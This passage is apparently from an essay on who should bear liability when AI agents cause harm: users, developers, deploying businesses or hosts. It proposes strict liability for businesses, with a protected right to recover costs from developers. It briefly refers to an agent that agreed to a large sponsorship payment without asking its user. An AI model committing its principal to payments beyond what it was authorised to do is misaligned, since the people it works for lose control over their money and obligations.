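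Yao would also often place liability on someone other than the user. Yao compares a user who gives an agent only a goal, as Sebastian Heyneman did before the Davos sponsorship, to a client who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The loss should then fall on whoever built or supplied an agent that could agree to a large payment without asking. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority would share the blame.

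Developers can reply that only deployers know the setting. A developer can't know why a roofer left his job or whether an invoicing agent needs the staff files. If it had to pay for every false email, it would be in the position of Hamdani's gatekeeper. It might charge careful and careless businesses the same high price, refuse small ones, or insist on reading their files. The roofing company, if it owed nothing, would have even less reason to spend £30 on closing its own files.

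Each side is right about different precautions, which counts against any rule that completely excuses either one. The AI LEAD Act would often let the deployer out of the case when the developer is solvent, as many are. Imposing a duty of care on both companies would avoid this problem, but the former roofer would have to work out which one had been careless before he could be sure of getting paid.

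A stranger harmed by a business's AI agent would have a simpler claim if the business were strictly liable for what the agent does. He would have one company to sue, and the business could then recover some or all of the money from the developer by showing that the model was at fault. The business and the developer, who have the records, would argue over blame between themselves. Hosts should probably have a lighter duty, such as negligence or a percentage of their clients' liability, because they can't see the facts behind a client's messages and would otherwise charge more than honest clients could afford.

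The right to recover would need protection from the contracts that the Future of Life Institute complains about. A roofing company can't negotiate with a large developer, so a developer that could cancel the right in its standard terms probably would. The roofing company would also need insurance or a bond, or the former roofer might win £40,000 from a business that has £15,000.
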